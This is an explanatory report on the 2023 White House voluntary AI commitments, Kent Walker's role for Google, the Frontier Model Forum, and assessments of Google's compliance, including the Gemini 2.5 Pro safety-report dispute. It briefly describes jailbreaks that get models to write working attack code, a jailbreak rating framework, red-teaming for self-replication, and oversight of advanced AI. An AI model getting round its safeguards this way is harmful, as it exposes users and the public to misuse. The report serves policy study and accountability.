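# Kent Walker, the White House voluntary AI commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

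## What did seven companies promise at the White House in July 2023, and what was Kent Walker's part?

On 21 July 2023 seven American AI companies made eight promises at the White House about how they would test, secure and describe their most capable systems. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No law required the promises, which the Biden administration called voluntary commitments. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. In September eight more companies made commitments, which the administration announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

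Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google and its parent company Alphabet, represented Google. The Washington Times's *Kent Walker* page also lists him as chief legal officer. His work therefore covered both the company's legal affairs and its arguments with governments about regulation.

### What Walker was asking of governments

Before he came to the White House, Walker had set out his position in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*, a post of 19 May 2023. He wrote that AI is "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well". He rejected calls to halt development because he thought a halt was unlikely to succeed and likely to forfeit much of the benefit. He wanted governments to pursue opportunity (research funding, training for workers), responsibility (common standards and "proportional, risk-based regulation") and security (trade controls on certain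 AI software, for instance).

*A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the Google white paper that the post introduced, gave the details and called for some binding rules. Developers of "high-risk" systems would have to document intended uses and known risks, submit to risk assessments by "independent internal or external experts", and disclose the results, with protection for trade secrets. Regulators could impose proportionate penalties after giving companies a reasonable chance to fix the problem.

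Google defined high-risk systems as those intended for applications that could significantly harm people or property, or cut off access to essential services. Because the definition was based on intended use, it could exclude a very capable general-purpose model not intended for a dangerous application. The July promises would instead set their scope by the model's capability.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable and received more than 1,400. In its June filing, Google proposed a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement for regulating AI. The hub would be the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal body that writes technical standards. The spokes would be the agencies that already oversee particular sectors, which would apply NIST's guidance to AI in their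 own fields. Google preferred this to a "Department of AI", a phrase from the filing quoted in Competition Policy International's *Google and OpenAI Disagree on Government Oversight of AI*. Walker told the Washington Post that AI would touch so many sectors that "we need regulators who understand the unique nuances in each of those areas".

Google's rivals wanted more centralised regulation. OpenAI and Microsoft favoured a new national agency to license developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?*. Anthropic wanted developers to report large training runs to regulators in advance and wanted adversarial testing to be mandatory before release, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA's Call For Accountability*.

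Google's approach to regulation is sensible in that hospitals and transport companies use AI in very different ways, and an agency that knows hospitals will probably write better rules for them. But the Washington Examiner pointed out that NIST has no enforcement power, and only Congress could give it some. The sector agencies can enforce rules only in their own sectors, and it is hard to see which of them would have been responsible for a general-purpose model that could help someone design a weapon.

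### The event, and what Walker did there

Anthropic and Inflection sent their chief executives, Dario Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman. The other five companies sent other senior executives, whom FedScoop named in *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* as Walker for Google, Brad Smith for Microsoft, Nick Clegg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Adam Selipsky, who ran Amazon's cloud business.

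Walker gave FedScoop a statement calling the day "a milestone in bringing the industry together to ensure that AI helps everyone". The same words appear in Google's post, *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together*. Most of that post described work already under way, such as a security framework, payments to people who report flaws, and adversarial testing. Google's new commitments included joining a public testing exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON the next month and "soon" building watermarking and metadata into its latest generative models.

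Walker represented Google at the event and explained the pledge in public, but the White House, Google and FedScoop do not credit him with drafting or negotiating any of the text. The White House wrote that it had "secured" the commitments, and Fortune, in *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023), described them as "brokered" by the administration. Both descriptions are consistent with bargaining between the administration and the companies, but they don't identify the negotiators.

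Google's May white paper had proposed a "Global Forum on AI" to develop shared practice on adversarial testing, bounties for finding flaws, and watermarking. All three appeared in the July promises, but this is only weak evidence that Google shaped them. OpenAI and Microsoft had told the Commerce Department in June that they already tested their models adversarially, and several of the ideas were common in the industry by then.

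### The eight commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the commitments, grouped under safety, security and trust. Some are much more precise than others.

**Safety.** The companies committed to internal and external *red-teaming*, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. The duty applies to every major public release of a new model within scope, and testers must give significant attention to five areas:

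- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- cyber capabilities
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including physical ones
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias

This is one of the more exact promises, since an outsider can at least ask whether a company tested for each item. The companies must draw on independent experts, but the text sets no minimum amount of testing and specifies no result that would require a company to hold a model back. The promise also covers only models released to the public, not those a company uses only internally.

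They also promised to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. That phrase in the heading is weak, but the paragraph under it firmly commits each company to establish or join a forum for developing and adopting shared safety standards. Anyone can check whether a company has joined one. The forum "can" facilitate the exchange of information, but members don't have to disclose anything in particular.

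On security, the companies agreed to treat unreleased *model weights* as core intellectual property. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The companies would limit access to staff whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store the weights in a suitably secure environment. These are recognisable security practices, but each company promised to protect weights only as well as its own most valuable trade secrets, so a company with poor security overall could meet the standard. The commitment aims to prevent "unsanctioned release", so it does not stop a company from publishing weights on purpose.

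The other security commitment is to reward outsiders for finding problems. A company can set up bounties, contests or prizes, or add its AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme. This is easy to verify, but it is also easy to satisfy because the text sets no minimum reward and doesn't require companies to fix what people report.

**Trust.** The companies promised robust ways of showing where AI-generated audio and images came from, using watermarking (a signal embedded in the content), provenance data (a record of its origin), or both. They also promised tools for checking whether content came from their own systems. This is the most technically specific of the eight commitments. The mark must identify the service or model but need not identify the user. The exceptions are wide, covering all text and any audiovisual material that people can readily tell from reality. The companies promised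 to mark content only from systems introduced after they had developed their watermarking, and they set no deadline for developing it.

The companies also agreed to publish a report for each significant new public release within scope. They usually do this in a *model card*, a developer's public document on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Each report should cover the company's safety evaluations, any serious weaknesses in performance, the model's effect on social harms such as unfair treatment of some groups, and the results of adversarial testing. Readers can check a published report against this list. But the text does not require companies to publish the report on the day of release, and it lets them withhold findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. This exception is reasonable, but each company decides for itself when it applies. The White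 House described the duty more strongly in the document's introduction, where it said companies would make the results of their risk assessments public.

The last two commitments are close to statements of intent. In the first, the companies would prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and privacy, and "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams. In the second, they would back education and training and support the development of frontier AI for problems such as climate change and cancer detection, although building advanced AI for useful purposes was already their business. Neither commitment has a budget, quantity or date attached, so it is difficult to say what would count as breaking it.

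### Which models, and for how long

Two clauses placed before the list decide how far it reaches.

The scope clause limits any commitment that mentions particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. A *frontier model* usually means a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the best ones in use, but these commitments cover only models that exceed them. The companies therefore did not have to red-team or publish reports on any product they had already released when they made the promises.

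The clause is less clear about which later models it covers. If "current" means July 2023, the threshold is fixed and more models will exceed it as the technology improves. If it means the time of release, the commitments tied to models apply only to a model more powerful than everything then available, and would not apply to one slightly behind a rival's best. The named examples make the fixed reading more natural, though the wording allows either. There is also no agreed measure of "overall more powerful", such as a benchmark score or an amount of computing power, and no outside body to settle a dispute. The limit matters least for information sharing, societal research and the use of AI on great challenges, which don't depend on the release of a particular model.

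In the one sentence on duration, the companies "intend" the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The commitments therefore have no expiry date and do not end with a change of president. But an intention is weaker than an undertaking, and the text contains no procedure for withdrawing. It also doesn't specify whose regulations would count. A federal statute covering the same issues plainly would, but a company could argue either way about a state or European law.

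The administration meant the arrangement to be temporary. It called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and its fact sheet of the same day, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, announced work on an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Biden said that managing the risk would "require some new laws, regulations, and oversight" (quoted in Mintz, *White House's Voluntary Framework*, 2023).

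### What could follow from a breach

The text sets no penalty and appoints no auditor. Fortune reported the day the commitments were announced that some of them call for outside oversight without specifying who will carry it out or hold the companies to account. Breaking a promise would most immediately hurt a company's reputation, but only if somebody noticed. Outsiders can see when a model card is missing, but they can't see lax control over who can copy the weights, at least until something goes wrong.

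The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, may still be able to act if a company breaks its commitments. It can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and a company that publicly promises one thing and does another may be deceiving them. The law firm Kelley Drye made this argument four days after the event in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary transatlantic privacy schemes, and had challenged false claims about following the advertising industry's own codes. It considers the overall impression a statement makes on a reasonable consumer, so loose wording is not a complete defence. State authorities have nearly identical powers.

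Kelley Drye thought the promises on testing and public reporting were specific enough to act on immediately, but conceded that others were vague or concerned the future. That seems right, and the need to show that consumers were misled further limits which promises could be acted on. A customer seems more likely to rely on a promised safety test than on a promise about access to model weights.

At best, this route holds companies only to what they chose to promise, and the FTC had relied on it before. In 2000 its commissioners voted 3–2 to ask Congress for an online privacy law. Within eighteen months the agency dropped the request and set about making online services disclose and follow their own privacy policies. In *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation* (2023), Samuel Levine, the FTC's head of consumer protection, called these choices "grave mistakes"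 and urged the agency to learn from them in dealing with AI.

The FTC does not appear to have brought any case over the White House pledges, but it has acted on AI in other ways. Its summary of its work up to January 2025 lists orders requiring companies to substantiate claims about AI safety, bias and efficacy, and a sweep against AI-powered scams and deceptive claims (FTC, 2025). Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* describes a change of emphasis since then. On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which an AI company may be deceiving users if it steers a model's answers towards undisclosed objectives. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reads the current federal approach as narrowing enforcement theories that might impede innovation while keeping the power to police deception. The legal basis for a case over a broken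 pledge therefore remains.

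## What is the Frontier Model Forum, and what can it require of its members?

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit association through which six AI companies support safety research, write guidance on testing and safeguards, and warn one another about dangers in their models. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company must meet conditions to join, but the Forum's public accounts of its membership and governance describe no power to audit, punish or expel a member.

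### How it began

One of the eight White House commitments required each company to establish or join a forum for shared safety standards. Four of the seven companies announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Their joint statement, which Anthropic (2023) published on its website, credited the US government and others with earlier work on AI safeguards but did not mention the commitment. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. Inflection, the seventh company, is not a member, though the commitment let each company choose its forum.

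The founders gave the Forum four aims:

- advancing AI safety research, including independent and standardised evaluations
- identifying best practices for developing and releasing frontier models
- sharing knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies
- supporting uses of AI against problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats

The last of these no longer appears among the Forum's stated mandates. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page now lists only best practices, science and information sharing, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. The White House pledge was broader because it also included testing for societal risks such as bias.

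In the joint statement, as published on Anthropic's site, Walker, speaking for Google, said the company was excited to share technical expertise with other leading companies, and added, "We're all going to need to work together to make sure AI benefits everyone." He did not mention regulation. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, came closer to the subject, saying that achieving AI's potential "requires oversight and governance".

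The founders defined frontier models as large, versatile models that can do more than "the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, that definition would admit only the company with the best model, so it could not have covered all four founders at once. The Frontier Model Forum now has a looser membership test, which a general-purpose model meets if it outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least twelve months. A company can therefore be somewhat behind the leader and still join. The Forum says it chose the broader definition to include more organisations that could contribute to its work.

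### Who controls it and who pays

The Forum falls under section 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce, and is funded by its members' fees. In its first year, to June 2024, it collected $2 million in dues and spent about $1 million, according to its tax return, which the website Siviq reproduces. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts revenue for the 2025 financial year at $3 million.

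The founders announced Chris Meserole as the first executive director on 25 October 2023, and Meserole's first employee started the following March. Each voting member appoints one person to the board. The six directors listed in the annual report all work for member companies, mostly in policy or public affairs. Google's director is Owen Larter, head of frontier policy and public affairs at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Walker is not on the board.

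In July 2023 the Frontier Model Forum's founders promised to establish an advisory board "over the coming months", with members from diverse backgrounds. A 2024 version of the Forum's *Our mission* page still said that a global advisory board would inform its work. The current version doesn't mention one, and neither does the annual report. The Forum does consult outside experts in its working groups, but its member companies, which it might need to criticise, appoint its entire governing board.

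### What a member has to do

The 2023 statement asked members to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to joint work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page turns these into more specific conditions. A member must:

- show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale
- acknowledge publicly that these models pose public safety and societal risks, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks
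- show that it reviews the safety of models throughout their lifecycle, and that a review may delay or suspend deployment
- show that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties
- take part in the Forum's activities and help fund its safety work for at least three years

A company's published guidelines are useful because outsiders can compare them with what the company does. But a company can meet the condition on safety reviews without ever delaying a model, because the review only has to be capable of leading to a delay. The company also supplies its own evidence that it qualifies, and the membership page describes no later check on whether it still does.

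Only voting members can appoint new members, according to the Forum's tax return. The membership page contains no procedure for resigning or for removing a member that breaks its promises. The Forum's charter or its contracts with members may well cover both, as the rules of associations often do. Asked on the tax return about public access to its governing documents, the Forum answered that it had spent the year developing them and had added information about membership and governance to its website.

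Judging by the public evidence, the Forum can reject applicants and ask members for money, participation and published safety guidelines. It has no visible way to make a member test a model more thoroughly or postpone a release. Google and its rivals have since considered stronger bodies. Google proposed a federally overseen regulator in June 2026, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report of a separate industry body similar to FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for US brokers.

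### What it has produced

The largest sum connected with the Forum is the $12 million in the AI Safety Fund, a research fund created in late 2023. The money came from the Forum's four founding companies, three philanthropic organisations (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences) and Jaan Tallinn. The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, originally ran the fund. The Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, which made the fund less independent of the companies whose products its grantees study.

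One grantee, SecureBio, used its grant to build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about the practical problems researchers meet when working with viruses. Many of the questions include original photographs or micrographs. A model that answers them well might help someone carry out dangerous laboratory work. Safety teams, regulators and academics can now use the test, so it benefits more than the Forum's members. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether models could help with bacterial weapons. As of the annual report, it had not released them, pending a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

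The Forum's other main product is written guidance. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 short issue briefs, beginning with one on red-teaming in October 2023, and five longer technical reports. The reports cover *frontier AI frameworks*, which are company policies that state which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Four of the reports, published between April and August 2025, cover testing for dangerous capabilities, setting risk thresholds, choosing safeguards and using outside assessors.

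The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) states that every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. In such a framework, a company sets a threshold, tests whether a model has reached it, and adds safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm. The Forum can help companies choose better thresholds and tests, but its guidance is not binding.

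Much of the Forum's work in 2026 has been about cyberattacks and AI agents, which can carry out tasks by themselves. Its latest project is a way to rate *jailbreaks*, techniques that get round a model's safeguards. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it provides, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The combined rating should help companies fix the most dangerous flaws first.

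This is a practical idea because two companies may now judge the same jailbreak differently. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. Five members supplied supportive statements for the launch. Meta did not, though that alone is weak evidence of whether it will use the ratings. The Forum has not announced a deadline for members to fix jailbreaks with high scores.

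### How members share information

The information-sharing agreement is the closest the Forum has come to what the White House asked for. The founders had promised secure ways to share information among companies, governments and others. Some twenty months later, on 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that every member had signed. The Forum had spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on what they could share and what legal protection they needed. Antitrust law was a difficulty because competitors that exchange information can face accusations of collusion.

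The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who is responsible.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons, mounting cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

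Sharing is voluntary, so if researchers at one member company discover a jailbreak that gets models to write working attack code, the company decides whether to tell the other members. If it tells them, it can send the jailbreak and technical details. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice*, a report may occasionally also include personal data, such as a suspected attacker's online identifiers, the prompts that person typed and the model's output.

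The other member firms can then receive the report through the Forum's private channel and check whether the same jailbreak works on their own models. They must keep any personal data confidential and use it only for AI safety and security. The Forum may disclose personal data to the authorities if it receives a valid legal demand or believes disclosure is necessary to prevent serious harm. The Forum's public descriptions of the agreement don't mention any duty on the recipients to fix their models or report back.

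Outsiders see very little of this. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. It did not give the number of reports, name the companies that sent them or give an example of a flaw fixed as a result. It is sensible to keep a working jailbreak secret, but a yearly count of reports and fixes would be much less risky to publish. Without one, it is hard to tell whether members share information often or hardly at all.

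The Frontier Model Forum also planned a pilot with companies outside its membership and said it would set up further channels with governments "as needed". The agreement does not currently give any government a right to the information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes briefings to government as voluntary, possibly informal, and shaped by mutual agreement about what is useful. Under incident reporting, by contrast, a company typically has to tell an authority what went wrong within a set period. The Forum's agreement may spread a warning quickly among competitors, but a company can still withhold an embarrassing discovery.

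### Is it a lobby?

On the day of the launch, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023) called the Forum "what may be the first true A.I. lobby". Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, told Confino that any attempt to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. Fagan expected lawmakers to depend on the companies because only the companies know in detail how their systems work. But he thought it was the policymakers' job to prevent undue influence.

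The Forum says that it "does not engage in lobbying". On its first tax return, it reported spending no more than $2,000 on lobbying, all of it in-house, and it may have spent nothing. Its members have their own lobbyists. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1 million. Their combined spending that quarter was nearly as much as the Forum received in its entire 2025 financial year.

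Still, the Forum does give the government its views. Between September 2024 and March 2026 it published five responses to federal requests or draft guidance, including one on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In June 2026 its executive director testified to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, promised not to advocate "specific policy measures", but recommended that policymakers strengthen existing information-sharing channels rather than create entirely new ones. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to the government.

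These requests are reasonable, and they would also benefit the Forum's members. So would action against *adversarial distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. Meserole told the subcommittee that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would fail unless the country also dealt with this practice, because the copied model gains the abilities without the safeguards. His argument is plausible, but distillation also lets rivals copy products that the members spent heavily to build.

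By Fagan's broad definition, the Forum therefore does some lobbying. But "lobby" is a poor description of an organisation that mainly produces tests and safety guidance, and its influence is more likely to come through that guidance. If regulators adopt the Forum's thresholds and methods because nobody else knows enough to write better ones, its member companies will have helped set the standards for their own products without having to lobby for them.

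## Have Google and the other companies kept their promises?

Google and the other companies have kept some of their promises, and outsiders cannot check several of the rest. In the most thorough assessment, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. Google scored 77%, behind only OpenAI and Anthropic.

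### How the companies scored

The 16 companies were the seven that made the commitments in July 2023, the eight that followed in September, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each based on an excerpt from the White House text. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the item described. Press reports and leaks didn't count. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

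OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%) and Apple came last with four (13%). Google's 23 points break down as follows.

| Commitment | Google's points | Average of all 16 | What Google missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 2 of 3 | 35% | Covering all five risk areas |
| Information sharing | 3 of 4 | 53% | A lasting arrangement with government |
| Protecting model weights | 1 of 3 | 17% or 23% | Security specific to weights; detecting insider threats |
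| Rewards for finding flaws | 1 of 2 | 34% | Setting up a new bounty, contest or prize |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 of 4 | 92% | Nothing |
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | 64% | Results of adversarial testing |
| Research on societal risks | 4 of 4 | 55% | Nothing |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | 35% | Helping citizens understand AI |

The companies had promised to give significant attention to five areas of risk, and a company earned the red-teaming point only if its public documents covered all five. Google's technical report on Gemini described tests for a broad range of risks, including weapons and societal harms. But the researchers found nothing in it on the effects of connecting the model to tools and other systems, so Google got zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point. The published reason for Anthropic's point doesn't mention tools either, so the researchers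 may have judged Google more strictly.

Google also has a reasonable complaint about the item on bounties. It added AI to its existing bug bounty programme, as the White House text allowed, and lost a point for not also setting up new rewards.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where most of them scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets no points for this commitment in their text and full marks in their table. The watermarking scores look much better than they should because companies that make no audio or images automatically got full marks. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

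Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. This is weak evidence that the Forum improves its members' behaviour, because membership alone could earn up to two of the 30 points, or about seven percentage points, and companies have to show some commitment to safety before they can join.

The main limitation of these scores is that they measure disclosure. A company that protects its weights extremely well but says nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and there are good reasons not to describe security measures in detail. The low scores on weights are therefore weak evidence of how safe the weights are. The researchers reply that companies could usually reveal more without a downside, since at least one company had publicly met each security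 item.

The method can also be too generous, because a published review process earns a point whether or not anyone listens to the reviewers. Google and Inflection were the only companies to get the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, and Google got it because its team reviews products before launch. Yet *Google breaks its promises*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, relayed a report in Wired that several of Google's reviewers had quit because they felt the company hadn't fully addressed their concerns about launches. Google added new roles to the teams after the complaints.

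### Google's own account

Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, a progress report from the months after the White House event, covers the eight commitments one by one. Outsiders can check much of it. Google took part in the public testing exercise at DEF CON, co-founded the Forum, extended its bug bounty programme to AI, and released a test version of SynthID, its tool for watermarking AI-generated images. It also published a report on how its AI red team works and began requiring election advertisers to disclose digitally altered material.

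Other claims are supported only by Google's own statements. The company said that hundreds of its experts had held more than 2,600 safety-focused conversations with a model at an internal event, and that this had made the technology safer. It did not publish what the experts found or what it changed as a result. Google also described "ongoing and systematic" adversarial testing of major products, but did not publish the results.

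The report gives the least detail on model weights. Google said that it was "prioritizing" safeguards for unreleased models and developing internal standards and controls, but it didn't describe a programme to detect insider threats, which the commitment specifically required. Google may well have one, since it has long protected valuable secrets.

Some of the evidence poorly matches the promise it is meant to support. Google listed a kiosk about its chatbot Bard and safety at a conference of state legislators as an example of information sharing. It cited more than $12 million paid to security researchers "last year" as an example of rewarding people for finding flaws, but those payments came before the pledge and covered its products in general.

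### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model that anyone could use for free. Google advertised the model's lead over its competitors but published nothing about its safety. Within days, Transformer argued that this broke Google's White House commitment to publish a report on each significant new release.

On 2 April, Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that model cards were "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini gave TechCrunch a different explanation, saying there was no card because Google considered the release experimental. The activist group PauseAI quotes his explanation in its timeline, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

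Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Most of its detail is about performance. The safety results consist of five automated comparisons with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one of them, the rate at which the model's text broke Google's safety policies fell by 3.6 percentage points. Google left out the rate itself, so readers can't tell how often the model broke the policies. Google also said it had red-teamed the model and tested it under its frontier AI framework, but it gave no results from either and mentioned no outside testers. It listed the model's main safety limitations as refusing too many requests and sounding preachy.

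Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". He thought Google might have released the model before finishing its safety tests, or might be withholding the results until the model reached all users. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). On 28 April it updated the model card to mention outside testers, without naming them, and a longer report followed in late June.

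The dispute then reached the British parliament. When asked in July for an assessment of Google's compliance, a minister replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). On 29 August, sixty parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" in *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), an open letter to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published by PauseAI. They asked Google to set a timetable for future safety reports, treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and name the outside bodies that test each model.

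In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Nolan (2025) reported that Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. But Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it on 25 March.

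### Which promise did Google break?

The critics relied on two different pledges. Transformer and Fortune's reporters cited the White House commitments, while the parliamentarians cited the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

The charge that Google broke its White House commitment is plausible but hard to prove. Gemini 2.5 Pro was very probably within the commitment's scope, since Google presented it as the best model available. But the commitment has no deadline, so publishing the model card three weeks after the model's release doesn't clearly break it. The April card's content is a bigger problem, because it included none of the promised adversarial testing results.

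PauseAI's charge that Google breached two of the Seoul commitments is stronger. The first commits companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google said it had done its own tests before release, and "as appropriate" leaves it a lot of room, so PauseAI claims only that Google violated the spirit of this commitment. The eighth commits companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing their models. Google could have met this by saying that no government had tested the model yet, but it didn't answer reporters' direct questions in April and didn't mention the institute's role until August. I would call that a modest breach, which Google partly repaired.

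Calling a model "experimental" is a poor defence for giving it to the public with no safety information, because people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. Early versions do change, and writing a full safety report on each one would be wasteful, but that only justifies writing a short report or restricting the early version to a small group of testers. The White House commitment covers public releases and has no exception for experiments. Google also took the performance results in its April card from the experimental March version, so it evidently thought the two versions were close enough to share a report.

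Other companies also fell short. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after the launch, and Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report on GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". That argument relies on uncertainty about which frontier the White House text referred to. GPT-4.1 was weaker than OpenAI's best models in 2025 but stronger than GPT-4, one of the frontier models of 2023.

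### Grades and releases in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Google a C, the company's newest independent grade. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the index in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. The evidence was mostly public, but Google DeepMind and four other companies also answered a questionnaire. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

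Google DeepMind came third with 2.01 points on a scale where an A is worth 4, behind Anthropic (2.66) and OpenAI (2.28). Its grade was the same as in the previous edition. It did best on information sharing (B-) and worst on existential safety (D), which covers plans for controlling AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers praised its watermarking but criticised the lack of a formal audit, and said it was unclear who inside the company could stop a release without its executives' agreement.

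They also found that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. However, those pledges came from the companies' own frameworks, and the White House commitments never included a pledge to pause.

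Google's C is consistent with its 77% in the earlier study, because Wang and colleagues mostly asked whether a company had disclosed a practice at all, while the institute's experts asked how good the practice was. The C also partly reflects matters that no company made promises about at the White House. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute did not try to grade how well companies protect their model weights, because the companies disclose so little about it that outsiders still can't assess that commitment three years after the pledge.

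Google's reporting has become more punctual. Google presented the Gemini 3.5 models at its developer conference in May 2026, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the latest update to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card to 19 May 2026, so the card was available by about the time of the launch, not three weeks later. The content has improved less clearly, since the institute's reviewers still found Google's model cards less detailed than those of the leaders.

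In September 2026 Google went further and withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. The White House commitments did not require this. They also don't require a company to report publicly on a model it withholds, so a company that holds a model back out of caution has to tell outsiders less about it than if it had released it.

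### Did the pledges change what companies did?

Much of what Google counts as keeping its commitments started before July 2023. It adopted its AI principles in 2018 and was among the first to propose model cards in 2019, according to a TechCrunch article summarised in Best of AI's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). It already ran a bug bounty programme, and it had announced plans for watermarking in May 2023, two months before the White House event.

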